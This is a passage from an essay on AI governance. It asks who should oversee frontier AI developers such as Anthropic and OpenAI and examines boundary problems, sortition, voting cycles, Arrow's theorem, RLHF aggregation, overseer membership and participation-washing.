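It follows that governments should decide who oversees the company. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) supports the first two premises but stops short of the third. It would accept credible substitutes for public authorship, such as rules that governments and companies make together and affected people can contest. Abiri also wants public institutions to hold the authority. He proposes that citizens help draft the constitutions developers use in training, but calls this only one of several possible paths.

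*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) turns the same concern into a grading scale. An arrangement gets the lowest grade for legitimacy if it exercises something close to government authority without democratic authorisation, and private actors make the decisions without answering to the people affected. If Anthropic's trust meets the first condition, it would be hard to argue for a higher grade, however wise its members are.

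But elected governments answer only to their own voters. If the United States authorised a release, it would have no mandate from the clerk in Manila or the patients in Nairobi. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, and China does not choose its government in competitive elections, so most of humanity would have little more say than it has now. In addition, *Lost in Translation* concludes that policymakers are not really paying attention to citizens' concerns about AI.

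Defenders can answer that voters can remove a government that ignores them, whereas the public cannot remove Anthropic's founders. Governments can also sign treaties and hand technical work to a specialist agency without giving up control. This reply is strong on questions of value, but winning an election gives no special insight into questions of fact. It would be a mistake for a parliament to settle whether a model is safe simply by voting, just as it would be a mistake for an expert to declare the model's risk acceptable, which is a question of value.

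The line between government and company can also blur. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic's trust in January 2026 and left it in August to run the company's policy work and its relations with governments. "Democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances," he said in Anthropic's announcement, adding that no place was more consequential for shaping that work than Anthropic. He may be right on both counts, but he now helps a company he once oversaw influence the terms that democracies set. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods in its rules for outside assessors, and a similar rule for trustees would have kept his two jobs further apart.

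### Let the company choose

The argument for letting the company decide starts from legal responsibility. If a model causes harm, a court is much more likely to hold the developer liable than a member of an ethics board or someone who answered a survey. Whoever has to answer for a decision should have the power to make it, since otherwise they are held responsible for other people's mistakes. On this view, a company may choose whose advice to take.

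The first premise is only partly true. A company can pay no more than it owns, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. If a developer with $200 billion in assets helped cause a pandemic that did $2 trillion of damage, it could cover at most a tenth. Other people would bear the rest, and no payment could compensate those who died. The company therefore has a financial reason to take risks it would refuse if it had to pay in full.

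The second premise does not support the conclusion either. A driver is liable for accidents she causes, but she doesn't get to pick her driving examiner. Being liable gives her a reason to drive carefully, but the examiner's job is to check whether she can.

Becoming a public benefit corporation does little to close this gap. Experts quoted in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News said that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. The company can thus define the good it promises to do and judge whether it has done it.

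Lawmakers could improve an AI developer's incentives with stricter liability and compulsory insurance. An insurer with its own money at stake would want to examine a model before covering it. But even if the developer could compensate every victim, the risk might still be unfair, because the people exposed to it had never accepted it.

The company knows its product best, and its staff must carry out whatever the overseers decide. These are better reasons to hear its views than to let it decide whose views count. A sensible arrangement might let experts estimate the risk, a public authority set the limit, and people outside its jurisdiction challenge that limit. Someone would still have to pick the experts and decide whose objections to hear.

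### Choosing the voters

If Anthropic let the public elect the fifth trustee, it could give the vote to its customers, to all Americans or to everyone on Earth, and the winner might depend on which group it chose. In the company's survey, people who used AI at work every day were less worried about job losses than people who never used it.

If Anthropic held a vote on who should be allowed to vote, someone would first have to decide who could take part. Holding an earlier vote to decide that would raise the same question, so someone has to choose the first group of voters without a vote.

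Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. Goodin calls it "constituting the demos", where the demos is the group of people entitled to rule. According to the philosopher Arrhenius, very little had been written about the problem until Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan took it up in the 1980s.

The all-affected principle was meant to stop the regress by replacing the first vote with a rule. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that it fails. According to the paper, only Goodin's expansive reading is coherent, but a rule that includes nearly everyone can't be used to draw boundaries between groups. The principle also doesn't provide a starting point outside existing institutions, so a court, a government office or a company would still have to decide who is affected.

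Designers of oversight bodies have practical ways to keep a company from controlling who decides which perspectives count. One is sortition, or choosing members by lot from a population. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that AI developers could learn from how citizens' assemblies select a representative group. They also consider letting people elect representatives or pass their vote to someone they trust.

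A lottery prevents the company from filling a panel with sympathetic members, but somebody must still choose the population it draws from. A panel of 100 adults living in the United States would include no residents of Manila, while a panel of 100 drawn from the whole world would include only four or five Americans on average. Chance can also leave out small groups: if a group makes up 1% of the population, a random panel of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none of its members. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but only for those they have thought of, and the people they invite can decline.

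Staggered terms replace members a few at a time. If a board of five has one vacancy a year, a company that gains control of appointments needs three years to install a majority. The delay protects a good board from a takeover, but it also makes a bad board harder to replace, especially where members elect their own successors.

Outside nomination lets organisations other than the company choose its overseers. A national academy might name a scientist, and a federation of trade unions might name a workers' representative. This stops the company from choosing the most sympathetic candidates, but somebody still has to choose the nominating organisations, and each of them may favour its own interests.

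The company may also keep some control. One of the four directors Anthropic's trust puts forward needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026) reports that the safeguards for that seat include a vote by employees, whom the company hires, if the company and the trust disagree.

In practice, someone always chooses the first set of perspectives without a vote. They can make that choice less arbitrary by publishing their reasons and letting the people they left out challenge it at fixed intervals. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be easier to defend if outsiders had this right.

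### A vote that nobody wins

Choosing the members is only half the problem, because they still have to combine their views. Suppose three groups of equal size must decide what a company should do with a new model:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients hoping for new medicines | Release | Release to vetted users | Delay |
| Hospitals worried about cyberattacks | Release to vetted users | Delay | Release |
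| Small businesses | Delay | Release | Release to vetted users |

The small businesses expect the vetted users to be their largest rivals. They would rather everyone waited, but if anyone gets the model, they want it too.

The groups now vote on two options at a time:

- **Release against vetted release:** release wins two to one, with the votes of the patients and the small businesses.
- **Vetted release against delay:** vetted release wins two to one, with the votes of the patients and the hospitals.
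- **Delay against release:** delay wins two to one, with the votes of the hospitals and the small businesses.

Whatever the company does, two of the three groups would prefer a particular alternative. This happens even though each group ranks the options consistently, because the majority's preferences form a cycle.

This gives a lot of power to whoever sets the agenda. If the chair first puts vetted release against delay, vetted release wins and then loses to release. A chair who wants a delay can start with release against vetted release. Release wins that round and then loses to delay. As long as everyone votes according to their rankings, the chair can get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes.

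A different way of counting would break the circle, but the choice of method can decide the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known methods each produce a different winner. The first method awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, the second eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, and the third ignores the narrowest majority in the circle.

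Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method can avoid this kind of trouble completely. Ideally, a method for ranking three or more options would produce a consistent order from any set of individual rankings. It would rank one option above another if everyone did, and its ranking of any two options would depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all these conditions.

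Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that the last condition should be relaxed. People's views on a delay could then affect whether release ranks above vetted release. Many methods allow this, and choosing among them is a value judgment, as the scoring rule in Anthropic's public vote showed.

AI developers already decide whose perspectives count when they train models, often without saying so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer uses the comparisons to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Conitzer and colleagues explain that this method assumes a single true standard behind everyone's judgments. If people disagree, the training still combines their views, but in a way that is hard to see. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later research, describes conditions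 under which this training provably violates properties that a good voting method should have.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that researchers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than for the one true morality. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed this idea in *A matter of principle?* (2025), which describes alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. They want AI systems to follow principles that come from a fair process and can be justified to the people the systems affect.

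Unlike a ranking, a claim includes a reason. In the example, the small businesses ranked vetted release last because they expected to be excluded. If the company agreed to vet firms of any size by published criteria, much of their objection would disappear. They might then rank vetted release second, and it would beat each of the other options by two to one.

Discussion won't always produce such a compromise. Someone who opposes any release also has a claim, and no vetting scheme will satisfy it. People may also disagree about which process is fair, which brings back the boundary problem. Even then, discussion would at least give the losing side a reason addressed to them.

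### Who the overseers are

The table below covers eight people on three bodies in autumn 2026. Kahn's list is the source for the trustees, and a Reuters report carried by KSL is the source for Anthropic's safety committee. For OpenAI, the table includes only the two directors who do not also sit on the company's board.

| Body | Date | Professions | Fields | Country of main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
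| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (4 members) | October 21 | Head of a health charity, head of a think tank, former central banker, professor | Global health, national security, economics, physics | United States: 4 |
| Safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board (2) | Late October | Chief executive, former White House official | Medicines, government | Switzerland: 1; United States: 1 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (2 of its members) | September 9 | Professor, researcher and government adviser | AI: 2 | United States: 2 |

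Of the eight, only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, both at OpenAI, specialise in AI. Seven work mainly in the United States, and all eight are men. None of them was chosen by an organisation that represents workers, patients or people in poorer countries.

The rest of OpenAI's committee has come from other fields. In 2024 its members included Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency (Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also a member, so he was helping to oversee his own company's safety. The membership has changed since.

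When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it named AI safety first among the kinds of expertise that the five trustees would have (*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). None of the four trustees in the table has a background in AI safety, but they could correct this when they fill the empty seat.

Meta's Oversight Board draws its members from more parts of the world, but it judges social media posts rather than frontier models.

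A count like this is weak evidence of what the overseers think. Neil Shah's charity works on health in poorer countries, so he may understand the problems of a hospital in Nairobi better than many Americans do. And a Kenyan trustee whom Anthropic's existing trustees picked would not necessarily speak for other Kenyans. Even so, eight people with such similar careers could easily overlook the same problem.

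### Would broader membership weaken technical scrutiny?

Some critics would change the membership in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz's complaint that the trust is a governance body rather than an AI safety body implies that it needs more people who understand the models. A trust with five seats can't easily add both representatives of the public and people who could notice that a test was too easy. Members who can't follow the evidence may have to rely on the company's summary of it.

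A calculation supports the critics. Suppose 101 people vote independently on whether a safeguard works. The majority will be right about 84% of the time if each person has a 55% chance of being right, but only about 16% of the time if each has a 45% chance. When laypeople are more likely to be wrong than right about a technical question, adding more of them makes the majority even less likely to be right.

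Conitzer and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite research on voting on factual questions and argue that input from a varied group is generally more accurate, because the group is less likely to miss something important. A nurse might know, for example, that her hospital takes months to install security updates. An AI researcher who assumed it took a week would underestimate the damage a cyberattack could do.

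Whether a variety of perspectives helps depends on what the members are asked to do. The critics have a strong case against one panel that votes on everything, but a weak one against a broad panel that decides in advance how much risk to accept and leaves specialists to estimate the risk. The broad panel would still depend on how the specialists presented their estimates, so it would need its own technical adviser, chosen by neither the company nor those specialists.

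### Consultation without power

Broad participation can also serve the company more than the people who take part. Sloane and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, and distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone paid to compare a chatbot's answers participates through work, since her judgments shape the model even if she has no say in how the company uses it. Someone who joins a weekend forum is closer to being consulted.

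Sloane and colleagues want developers to recognise design participation as work and to fit consultation to its context. They argue that participation in the name of justice must be genuine and long-term. They see a conflict between these demands and the industry's wish for products that work the same way everywhere. They also propose a database of failed attempts at participation so that later designers could learn from them.

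Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, are more hopeful about participation but ask who should benefit most from it. Most of them worked at Google or DeepMind, so this is partly a criticism from inside the industry. They consider participation essential for understanding what historically marginalised communities need. But a company can learn a lot from such a community and use what it learns mainly to sell a better product.

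This criticism applies to many of the exercises AI companies have run, since the companies usually did not promise participants that their answers would change anything. Favourable publicity from such an exercise can even do harm if lawmakers conclude that the public already has a say.

Participants in a public consultation can influence a release decision without having the final word, but companies can fairly object to handing the decision itself to 1,000 strangers who bear no responsibility for the result. A better defense of consultations without any power is that they can still leave a public record for outsiders to cite against the company. The record helps only if the company asked about something that matters and published the inconvenient answers too.

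*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* offers a way to tell useful consultation from token consultation, using three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must receive information, have a chance to debate it, and be able to pass judgment with some consequence. A typical company survey only partly meets the first condition and doesn't meet the third.

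A company could get much closer without giving up the final decision. It could show participants the main evidence for and against a policy, and commit beforehand to changing the policy if, say, two-thirds of them rejected it. It could also pay the same people to come back a year later, show them what it had done, and publish their verdict unedited.
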